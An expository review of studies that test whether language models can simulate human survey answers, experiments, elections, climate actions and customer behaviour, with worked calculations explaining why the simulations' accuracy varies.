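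The Milgram simulation is the most interesting of the four because people's behaviour differed so much from what people expected. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks of up to 450 volts. In the first published version, 26 of 40 continued to the end, although Yale students who had only heard the procedure described expected about one person in a hundred to do so. A model that reproduces high obedience has therefore matched people's behaviour rather than their predictions.

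But Milgram's result is one of the most retold in psychology, so a model may have been trained on accounts of it. Aher and colleagues addressed this by inventing a new scenario with a similar structure. The new scenario has no human results, so the comparison still assumes that people would behave in it much as they did in Milgram's experiment.

Economists took up the idea soon afterwards. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, the latest version of a paper first drafted in 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, a play on *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They compare their simulations to theoretical models, which can be useful without being accurate, and say that the results still need to be confirmed in people.

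Horton and colleagues' first example is a vignette by Kahneman and colleagues (1986), in which a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the vignette to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning personas objected more than right-leaning ones, and larger increases drew more objections. The pattern held across dozens of variations, including translations and different products.

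It is harder to say how closely this matches the human result. Left-leaning personas always called the $20 price unfair, while 82% of the human participants did. Horton and colleagues suggest that the original sample, from Toronto and Vancouver, may have leaned left, but nobody recorded the participants' politics. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 simulated answers were identical, an extreme case of the narrow spread that Li described.

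### How many of the replicated experiments were hypothetical

The usual claim is that most human results in these comparisons are answers to imagined situations. Four of the studies can be sorted by the kind of situation the original participants faced.

| Study | Experiments | Stated answers | Choices with real or apparent stakes | Judgements of fact or grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 156 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
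| Yeykelis and colleagues | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Horton and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Aher and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two stated-answer experiments in the third row are the snow-shovel question and a task in which people divide an imaginary budget between car safety and highway safety. The other three are allocation games by Charness and Rabin (2002), lottery valuations by Oprea (2024), and a field experiment in which a minimum wage changed whom real employers hired. The allocation games and lottery valuations paid participants according to their choices, as is usual in experimental economics. In the last row, the ultimatum game is normally played for money, and Milgram's participants believed that the shocks were real.

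Of the 210 experiments, 203 (97%) measured stated answers. The claim therefore holds for these studies, but only because the two largest studies deliberately selected such experiments. The two smaller studies contain more experiments with stakes than without. Adding the archive of 70 survey experiments would further raise the share that measured stated answers, and *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its primary tests included no field experiments.

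Other replications are harder to classify. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, which studies decisions about matters such as stock and queues. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model failed to reproduce six of them, while the largest reproduced seven. The experiment the models most often failed to reproduce was about how waiting time affects what customers buy. Laboratories in this field often pay participants according to their results, so some of the nine may belong with the paid choices. There seems to be no count for the literature as a whole, which Horton and colleagues put at thousands of experiments.

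### A choice that exists only in writing

Even the five experiments with real or apparent stakes become hypothetical when a researcher turns them into prompts. Aher and colleagues print an extract from a simulated Milgram session in which a persona called Ms. Wagner reaches 315 volts and the learner pounds on the wall. Ms. Wagner asks the experimenter what to do and then pushes the stop button. Milgram's participants found the experiment frightening, but in the simulation the pounding and the button are just text, which makes it another vignette.

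Models also have no money at stake in games that people play for money. In one such game, a player chooses between $5 for each of two people and $4 for herself with $9 for the other. A model can name either option without giving up any money, just as it could name any donation in the £97 lottery. Horton and colleagues found that models told to care only about equality chose equal outcomes in the Charness–Rabin games, while those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total and those told to be selfish chose what paid them most. Without such an instruction, some models chose the largest total and others tended to choose selfishly, so a researcher's conclusion about whether people are generous or selfish would have depended on the model used. The team then combined different types of simulated player into samples that came closer to human play in more complicated games.

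A model with nothing at stake can still predict what people do for money, just as an economist can without playing the game. But a match can show that the model is predicting real rather than hypothetical choices only where the two differ. In Brañas-Garza and colleagues' £1 dictator game, people gave about the same amount whether the money was real or imaginary. A model that matched the paid players' average gift would also have matched the unpaid players', so nobody could tell from the average which group it was imitating.

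### Errors in ordinary survey answers

Models also make substantial errors when they only have to predict what people say. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether synthetic respondents could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*).

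Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, measured similar errors in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), a review of research with language models, also concludes that simulations do well on issues that people discuss widely online.

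Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample averages out random variation but can't remove a mistake the model makes about everyone. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

Errors were larger for subgroups than for the whole population. THESEUS missed by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 overall. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test on common political questions, in which the overall error stayed within four points, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. An overall estimate can look accurate because subgroup errors cancel. If a model overestimates support by 10 points in one half of the population and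 underestimates it by 10 points in the other, its overall estimate is exactly right.

Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups, while THESEUS made the opposite error and pulled every party group towards an even split. A correction that shrinks group differences would therefore improve simulations like Pew's but make those like THESEUS's worse.

Evidence on individuals is also mixed. Park and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yeykelis and colleagues, built agents that reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would match 68%. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a newer study, which found that digital twins do not yet replicate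 the views of the individuals they are based on.

Election results allow predictions to be checked against what people actually did. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions with the results of 14 races in November 2026. Synthetic survey data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, and averages of polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) A model that imitated the polling averages perfectly would therefore still have missed by 6.4 points. Polling is difficult partly because pollsters must work out who will vote. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that surveys capture candidate preferences fairly accurately, but that people predict their own behaviour badly and tend to report aspirations.

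## Survey experiments compared with field experiments

Elections test whether a simulation can predict how people act, but most experimenters want to predict what will change people's actions. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer report the largest test of simulated treatment effects, which uses the archive of 70 American survey experiments mentioned earlier. They also assembled a second archive that includes field experiments, in which researchers record what people do in their ordinary lives.

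### Seventy survey experiments

The original researchers preregistered all 70 experiments, putting their plans on record in advance, and used nationally representative samples. The experiments measured 469 treatment effects in total. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample of Americans taking part in each experiment.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the human ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. At that correlation, the simulated effects account for 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the human effects.

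GPT-4 was probably not just recalling published results. In the earlier version, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies that had not been posted publicly before the training cutoff. Pooled forecasts from people were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Combining the two gave better predictions than either alone, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, so the people and the model must have made partly different mistakes.

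GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less well. Bickley puts the simulated effects at around twice the real ones. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that the predictions came closest to the human results when multiplied by a scaling factor of 0.56, which would reduce a predicted effect of 10 points to 5.6. The correlation doesn't measure this error, because predictions exactly double the real effects would still correlate perfectly with them.

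Researchers can therefore use the raw predictions to choose the better of two messages, but not to decide how many participants an experiment needs. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who trusted the raw predictions would recruit only 31% (0.56²) of the participants required.

Accuracy was also somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Pew, by contrast, found its synthetic respondents especially unreliable for Republicans. The two results are compatible because Pew tested levels of opinion, and a model can be wrong about a group's opinions while correctly predicting how much a message will change them.

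All outcomes in the main archive of the 2024 version were self-reported, so the correlation of 0.85 describes how well GPT-4 predicts changes in what people say. A misuse test in the *Nature* paper examined whether GPT-4 could pick out social media content likely to lower people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such content might still help someone choose the most harmful post from an existing set. This test also concerned stated intentions, so we can't infer from it how many people would go unvaccinated.

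### From single experiments to megastudies

A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as a few dozen text messages that encourage people to get a flu vaccine. The second archive in the *Nature* paper contains 15 megastudies with 606 effects, and the correlations were lower there. The 2024 version had nine megastudies with 346 effects, and Hewitt and colleagues reported separate correlations for survey and field megastudies.

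| Experiments (2024 version) | Correlation with human effects | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 70 survey experiments | 0.85 | 72% |
| Survey megastudies | 0.47 | 22% |
| Field megastudies | 0.27 | 7% |

The larger drop is between the first two rows, which both come from surveys, so something other than the move from survey answers to behavior must have caused most of the decline. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that a model trained on what people say can't predict what they do.

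The last drop, from 0.47 to 0.27, is also uncertain. If the 346 effects were independent and split evenly between surveys and the field, the drop would be about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. But the effects are not independent, because interventions in one megastudy usually share a control group. With only nine megastudies, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the drop.

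A persona can't get vaccinated, so for behavioural outcomes such as vaccination the researchers asked GPT-4 how likely the person would be to act. They then compared the effect on this stated likelihood with the effect on what people actually did, which is a revealed preference. Even a perfect simulation of survey answers could fail this comparison, because people don't always do what they say they intend to do (the intention–behaviour gap).

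The gap between intentions and vaccination affects the ranking of messages only if it varies between them. Suppose one message explains how flu harms older relatives, and another says that a dose is waiting at the local pharmacy. The first might raise intentions more, while the second might raise vaccination more because it removes a small obstacle. Asking about intentions would then rank the messages wrongly. This is bias in a treatment effect, and no single scaling factor can remove it. If every message instead raised vaccination by a third of what it added to intentions, the correlation between the two effects across messages would be unaffected.

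### Other reasons for the drop in the field

Megastudies are hard to predict partly because their interventions resemble one another. The main archive mixes experiments on different subjects, some with large effects and some with almost none, so a model can score well by telling the two kinds apart. In a megastudy it has to rank competing ways of doing the same thing. The size of the resulting drop can be worked out under simple assumptions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the interventions' true effects, m the standard deviation of the model's errors, and e that of the sampling error in the human results. If these are all independent, the correlation between predicted and measured effects is

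r = σ² / √[(σ² + m²)(σ² + e²)].

Suppose m and e are both 2 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is 16 / 20 = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 1 / 5 = 0.2, even though the model's errors are the same size.

The formula also separates the model's errors from noise in the human data. With enough participants to make e practically zero, the second correlation would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. Even large field experiments can be noisy, because a single message has little influence on whether someone gets vaccinated compared with illness, work and the weather that week.

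Field interventions also include things that are hard to put in a prompt, such as a phone call, a video or a change to how a clinic books appointments. A simulated participant gets only a written description of these. It also processes every message in full, whereas many real recipients never open theirs. Suppose message A raises vaccination by 10 percentage points among people who read it, but only 20% do. Message B raises it by 5 points among its readers, and 60% read it. Across everyone who was sent a message, A adds 2 points and B adds 3. Even a simulation that predicted the effect on readers perfectly would therefore rank the two messages in the wrong order.

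Expert forecasters also did poorly. In the *Nature* paper, their pooled predictions of megastudy results were about as accurate as GPT-4's. This is evidence that the drop in accuracy did not come mainly from the question about intentions, because experts forecasting a vaccination rate can allow for people who intend to get vaccinated but never do. The experts may have done poorly for different reasons, but the simplest explanation is that these results are hard for anyone to predict.

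A fairer test would also put the question about intentions to real people who had read the same messages. If their answers ranked the messages well and GPT-4's did not, the imitation would be the problem, but if both ranked them poorly, the problem would be stated intentions. Gandhi's experiments come close to providing such answers for five nudges, and people's hypothetical answers there gave only noisy estimates of the nudges' real effects. We shouldn't expect an imitation of those answers to do much better.

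### Choosing among published findings

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu report a much more encouraging result for field experiments. GPT-4o correctly predicted 78% of 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, on subjects such as job discrimination, schooling and household finance.

Claude 3 Opus first summarised each experiment's goal, treatments, duration, outcomes, participants and procedure. It also extracted the conclusions and wrote two false alternatives to each. For the finding that housing vouchers reduce employment, for example, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. GPT-4o then read the summary and picked one of the three conclusions, without simulating any participants. It did best when the prompt told it to list the decisive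 features of the experiment before choosing.

A model that picked at random would be right a third of the time. The effective chance level is probably higher, since journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect. If the "unrelated" option is almost never correct, a model that guessed between the other two would be right about half the time. Suppose GPT-4o could work out some of the answers and guessed the rest. A score of 78% would mean that it worked out 67% of them if its guesses were right a third of the time, and 56% if they were right half the time. Both figures are well above zero, but a reader who sees "78%" may think it worked out more of the answers than that.

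The task also required predicting only the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income", which most people could guess. This helps to reconcile the 78% with the correlation of 0.27 in field megastudies, where nearly all the interventions aim to change an outcome in the same direction and the difficulty is in predicting which has the largest effect. Megastudies also report interventions that had no effect, which are less likely to appear among the conclusions of an ordinary paper.

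Memorised results could inflate the score further, because most of these papers were public long before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed papers from 2024 separately and found higher accuracy than in any other year. This is only partly reassuring, because economists often circulate a working paper for years before a journal publishes it. GPT-4o's training data may therefore have included the results of an experiment published in 2024.

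The summaries also leak information about the results in a subtler way, because they came from finished papers. By the time economists write up an experiment, they know which outcomes changed, and they describe the study accordingly. The team checked by hand that no summary gave away a conclusion, but that doesn't undo the economists' choice of what to write about. The same checks showed that 377 of the conclusions Claude had extracted, or 23% of the total, were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers, and the team discarded them.

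The model answered each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Repeating a question would therefore rarely expose a mistake, and a researcher who took a consistent answer as a sign of accuracy would often be misled.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, on weak evidence. Topic and emotional tone together accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model and prompt, and the relation was not statistically significant for the most accurate combination of model and prompt. Claude's content filter also blocked the labelling of 306 conclusions, which may well have been the most sensitive ones. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, accuracy was also about 78% in another version of the study, which covers 319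 experiments, and was lower for research on gender or outside Western countries. In the version with 276 experiments, gender made little consistent difference.

### Forecasting a result without imitating anyone

Simulating participants and forecasting a finding are different tasks, even when the same model does both. To simulate an experiment, a researcher asks the model for one person's answer at a time and calculates the treatment effect as the difference between the group averages. To forecast the result, the model uses a description of the whole experiment. It can also draw on similar studies, the usual size of effects in the field, and the fact that people don't always do what they say. A faithful simulation of a survey respondent shouldn't correct for this gap between words and actions, because the respondent would exaggerate.

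In an early example, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, close to the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07. These figures all come from a single experiment.

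*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is a much broader test, with current models and better protection against memorised answers. The models read preregistrations and analysis plans, most of which economists had written for randomised trials, and forecast the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the relevant model's training data ended, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports. Vivalt also told the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final sample but some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that memorised results are a hazard in studies with looser screening.

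The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. Vivalt also took an older collection of development programmes and predicted each study from earlier and later trials of the same programme on the same outcome, with a median error of 0.093. The two collections differ, so their errors are not directly comparable, but the last result does show that one real trial can be a rather poor guide to another of the same programme.

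A good part of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials rather than from the model. For the 19 papers that allowed it, Vivalt estimated how much of the squared error came from sampling variation in the published results. Removing that part reduces GPT-6 Astra's average squared error by 39%, from 0.0236 to 0.0145.

The forecasts also needed less shrinking than GPT-4's simulated effects to match the reported effects. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the reported effect was higher by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.056 under the scaling factor for the simulations. The switch from simulation to forecasting may explain some of this difference, but the forecasting models are also several generations newer and the experiments are different. Measuring the method's contribution would require running both methods on the same trials with the same model.

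The forecasts came with ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The ranges are more useful than the consistency of GPT-4o's answers about published findings, because they give a researcher some warning of which predictions to distrust.

The sample favours experiments that are easy to describe. To prepare the test, models generated 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but most of the questions had no clear counterpart in the published results. After further screening, 1,459 questions remained. Studies with longer protocols also tended to be easier to forecast, though this varied between models.

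Some of the questions concern choices with consequences, such as how much a set of pricing changes would alter the percentage of a shop's visitors who buy something. A model can answer that question without predicting what any visitor would say. But Vivalt's headline figures pool all the outcomes, so they don't show whether the forecasts are as accurate for purchases as for survey answers.

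## Simulated answers compared with recorded actions and purchases

The most direct way to compare what people say with what they do is to record both for the same people. The survey and field megastudies differed in too many other ways to isolate the difference between answers and actions. In a climate experiment across 63 countries, every participant answered questions about climate change and then decided how much work to do for the environment.

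### Eight pages, eight trees

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. In one, the researchers told participants that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. In another, participants wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The control group read a passage of literature, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*. Participants then rated four statements from 0 to 100, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", and said how much they supported nine policies, including higher carbon taxes.

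*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which documents the data, explains that participants in the final task could work through up to eight pages of numbers, and the researchers donated one tree for each completed page. Participants could stop at any page. Each page had 60 two-digit numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 27. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* notes that a page counted only if the participant got at least 80% right. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* describes the task as tedious by design, because it measures how much boredom people will put up with to help the environment.

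The number of pages is therefore a revealed preference, but a narrow one, because someone can worry a great deal about the climate and still prefer to help in ways other than searching for digits.

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate 59,508 of these participants, from 62 countries. Each persona included the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, self-rated social status, political orientation and estimate of how many climate scientists agree. Personas in the treatment groups also included the intervention text. The model then answered the belief, policy and action questions in three separate runs. For the action, it only had to give a number from 0 to 8.

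### Errors for attitudes and for effort

Li and Ji converted the action score to a 0–100 scale, so one page is worth 12.5 points. They also fitted a linear regression, which predicts each outcome from a weighted sum of the traits in the persona. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the predictions and the human results.

| | Belief | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
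| One person's score: regression | 15.3 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| One person's score: three models | 16.0–18.0 | 15.2–17.2 | 40.6–43.1 |
| Treatment effect: regression | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Treatment effect: three models | 6.5–12.5 | 3.4–6.5 | 8.6–16.6 |

The models predicted individual scores almost as well as the regression did. Their errors for action were large, at more than three pages out of eight, but so were the regression's. The persona evidently contains little information about who will do the task. If half of all people completed every page and half completed none, and nothing in the persona distinguished them, any prediction would be wrong by four pages on average.

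The models' average scores were more informative. For belief, they were within a point of the human average. For action, GPT was 13.6 points too high, Gemini was 7.9 too high, and Claude was 12.8 too low. GPT's and Claude's errors were about one page each, in opposite directions. If the models had only learned to exaggerate as people do in questionnaires, all three should have been too high. Li and Ji's comparison can't settle whether they learned this, because it includes people's real choices and the models' simulated answers but not people's own guesses about how many pages they would complete.

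The regression estimated treatment effects much more accurately than the models, but Li and Ji trained it on 80% of the human data from each condition, while the models had none of these data. The regression therefore indicates how much accuracy was possible, but comparing it directly with the models would be unfair.

Some of the error in the treatment effects also comes from the human data. Li and Ji calculated each effect separately by country, which leaves an average of about 80 people in each group. The errors in the table imply that individual action scores have a standard deviation of at least 40 points. The difference between two groups of 80 then has a standard error of

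40 × √(2/80) = 6.3 points,

so even someone who knew the true effect would miss the measured one by about five points on average. Against that floor, Claude's error of 8.6 points for action is not much worse than the regression's 7.1, while GPT's 14.7 and Gemini's 16.6 are clearly worse.

*SimBench* (2025), which tests models on 20 datasets of human behaviour, also found that models simulate stated opinions and self-assessments best and do worse on choices. However, its examples of choices include hypothetical moral dilemmas, so the difference may depend on the type of question as much as on the stakes.

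### Better imitation without better effects

Li and Ji tried to improve the simulations with two other prompts. One added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. The other had the model infer the person's values, beliefs about the environment and sense of obligation before answering. It was based on value–belief–norm theory, in which values shape beliefs, beliefs create a sense of obligation, and obligation leads to action.

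The six examples made the simulated countries resemble the real ones more closely, but they did serious damage to some of the estimated effects. Claude's error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. The value–belief–norm prompt reduced the average error in treatment effects by 34% to 41%, depending on the model, but nearly all of the gain was in belief and policy support. In one model, the error for belief fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points, while the error for action went from 8.4 to 8.7. (The article's text attributes these figures to GPT, but its supplementary table gives the starting value of 12.5 to Claude.)

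A second experiment, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, used the same tree-planting task. When Li and Ji simulated it, the prompt with the six examples had the smallest error for individuals (21.1 points) but an error of 19.3 for treatment effects. The value–belief–norm prompt had the largest error for individuals (29.7) but an error of only 4.3 for treatment effects. A researcher who chose the prompt that best matched individual answers would have had an error in treatment effects more than four times as large as with the value–belief–norm prompt.

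The same problem arises when researchers choose where to trust a simulation. Of the ten countries in which GPT matched individual answers best, only two were among the ten in which it estimated the effects best. This weakens the case for the validate-then-simulate approach that Hullman and colleagues describe, at least when the validation checks only whether simulated answers match real ones.

### Simulated people act on their beliefs

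Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with effort (0.11), so someone whose belief was one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.11 standard deviations above average on the task. In the GPT simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the value–belief–norm prompt.

The treatment effects followed the same pattern. An intervention's effect on belief was almost uncorrelated with its effect on action in people (−0.03), but the correlation was 0.82 in GPT's simulations with the value–belief–norm prompt. A campaigner who relied on these simulations would conclude that a message that convinces people also gets them to plant trees. However, noise in the human data pulls the human correlation towards zero, so the true difference is probably smaller.

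Li and Ji suggest that the exaggeration comes from the models' training text. When people write about what they did, they tend to give reasons for it, so their beliefs and actions seem to fit together. Someone who worries about the climate but does nothing is less likely to write about it. This explanation is plausible, but Li and Ji did not examine what happens inside the models.

The prompts probably also contributed to the correlation of 0.75. The basic prompt instructed the model to keep its answers "internally consistent" with the profile and with earlier responses. The value–belief–norm prompt went further, because it is based on a theory in which beliefs lead to action.

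There is also a statistical explanation, which doesn't require the model to misunderstand people at all. Suppose that a model gives its best guess for each persona instead of imitating one particular person. Best guesses leave out everything about people that the persona doesn't reveal, and this makes them correlate more strongly than real scores do. If the parts of belief and action that the persona can't predict are unrelated to each other, then

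r(real scores) = r(best guesses) × √(R²₁ × R²₂),

where R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of the variation in belief and action that the persona accounts for. Suppose these shares are 25% and 5%. Even if the best guesses for belief and action were perfectly correlated, people's real scores would correlate at only √(0.25 × 0.05) = 0.11.

All three models' answers varied less than people's, as expected under this explanation. Even if it is correct, a simulated sample of this kind would mislead anyone who used it to study how belief relates to action. But the remedy would be to restore the missing variation between individuals rather than to change how the model relates beliefs to behaviour. Researchers could find out how much of the exaggeration has this cause by calculating the same correlation for a regression's predictions, which are best guesses by construction.

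### Telling the model to separate the two

Li and Ji also tried asking GPT directly to treat attitudes and behaviour as different things. In one version of the prompt, they described people's views on climate change and their everyday behaviours as "related but distinct" and told the model to infer them separately. In another, they wrote that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do, because of habit, cost and social context. They tested both versions on three interventions.

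Telling the model to infer the two separately hardly changed its answers on belief and policy and did not consistently improve its estimates of the effects on action. The more specific warning had mixed results. For the message about scientific consensus, the error in the estimated effect on action fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points. For a message about changing social norms, it stayed at about 0.1. For an exercise in which people imagined themselves in 2030, it rose from 0.24 to 0.88, because the model went from slightly overestimating the effect to underestimating it.

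These errors are small because Li and Ji calculated them for each intervention as a whole, not country by country. Two of the three started so close to zero that no instruction could have reduced them much. Li and Ji also judged the instructions by the errors in treatment effects, so we can't tell whether the correlation between belief and action fell. The test therefore gives little support for this kind of instruction, but it doesn't rule out that a better one would work.

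Another of their experiments suggests that GPT can detect a persuasive message but does not reliably predict what people will do after reading it. When they removed the persuasive content from the consensus message, GPT's overestimate of its effect on belief shrank by 4.5 points, so the argument was affecting the model's estimates. Its estimates for action did not change in any consistent way.

### Believing and sharing false claims

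Simulated answers can also exaggerate the agreement between beliefs and stated intentions. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used models to simulate three surveys about misinformation, two American and one South Korean, with 1,571 participants in total. Believing a false claim was more strongly linked to being willing to share it in the simulated answers than in the real ones. In the health survey, for example, participants rated the accuracy of the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and then their willingness to share it with friends or family.

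| False claims about | Correlation in people | Correlation in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Public health (US) | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change (US) | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics (South Korea) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People have many reasons to keep their beliefs to themselves, and some share claims they don't believe. In the climate survey, half of the participants believed that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity, but only a fifth were willing to share the claim.

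Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before calculating these correlations. Averaging removes the quirks of each model, which can raise a correlation, so a single model might exaggerate less. The demographics, attitudes and social contacts in the personas together accounted for 58% to 87% of the variation in simulated answers with the three prompt formats, but only 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers. We would expect this from models that give a best guess for each type of person.

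The models also relied on different parts of the persona. Each persona described the people the participant talked to, and this information helped predict what the human participants believed and shared. Removing it made little or no difference to predictions of the simulated answers, which depended mainly on attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and use of social media.

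The simulations exaggerated how closely one stated answer follows another. Nobody in these surveys actually shared anything, so the link to real sharing could be even weaker.

### Customers who didn't buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. The parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, and 793 of the conversations led to a verified payment. Chen cut those conversations off at the moment of payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

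Chen picked points about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a model received a description of the customer and the real conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. The real customer's next message was already on record. A second model then placed both messages on the same scale:

- 0: resisting
- 1: exploring
- 2: engaging
- 3: considering
- 4: deciding

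The simulated score minus the real score shows whether the model made the simulated customer too interested. Both messages follow the same conversation, so what the sales agent said earlier can't explain the difference between the scores.

The main test covered 374 of the conversations, about half of which had ended in payment. On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 too high for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25% of the real messages and 14% of the simulated ones expressed resistance, while 22% of the real messages and 40% of the simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. In both groups of messages, 4% seemed about to buy. In one conversation, for example, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated customer asked "How much?"

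The average error for buyers is small because larger errors at different stages of the conversation partly cancel out. The simulated buyers were too interested early on (by 0.20) and in the middle (by 0.28), but too hesitant near the end (by 0.20).

The obvious fix was to tell the model that it could be bored, curt or impatient and shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. Chen considers this a failure because the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The last column in this table is an additional calculation that weights the two groups by their shares of all 2,790 conversations (28% buyers and 72% non-buyers).

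| Simulated customer | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Difference | Weighted average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.29 | +0.02 |

The difference between the groups is a poor test, though, because even a perfect simulator would fail it. Suppose that 28% of the customers who reach a certain point in a conversation will later buy. Their next messages score 3 on average, and the other customers' score 2. A simulator that is given only the conversation so far can't tell the two groups apart, so its messages should average 2.28. They will be 0.72 too low for the buyers and 0.28 too high for the non-buyers. These errors differ by 1 point, even though the simulator's average across all customers is correct.

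Chen also finds that the difference between the groups grows from 0.05 early in the conversation to 0.71 near the end, and interprets this as an accumulating failure. But real messages reveal more about the outcome as the decision approaches, so the difference would grow even with a perfect simulator. The weighted average error is 0.24 early, 0.39 in the middle and 0.30 near the end, so it does not grow steadily.

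The better evidence is that the ordinary simulated customers were too interested on average, whereas a perfect simulator's customers would not be. By the same standard, the instruction to lose interest worked rather well, reducing the weighted average error from 0.31 to 0.02. But wording that suits one matchmaking service could easily overcorrect elsewhere, as Li and Ji's warning did for one of their interventions.

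### What a sales agent would learn

Companies test sales agents on simulated customers, and can also train the agents on them by rewarding whatever gets a good response. Chen's results suggest that such training would reward pressure. After the agent pitched the service, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. When the agent pushed for a sale, 19% of real customers resisted, compared with 11% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the proportions who seemed to be considering a purchase were nearly the same (4% and 5%).

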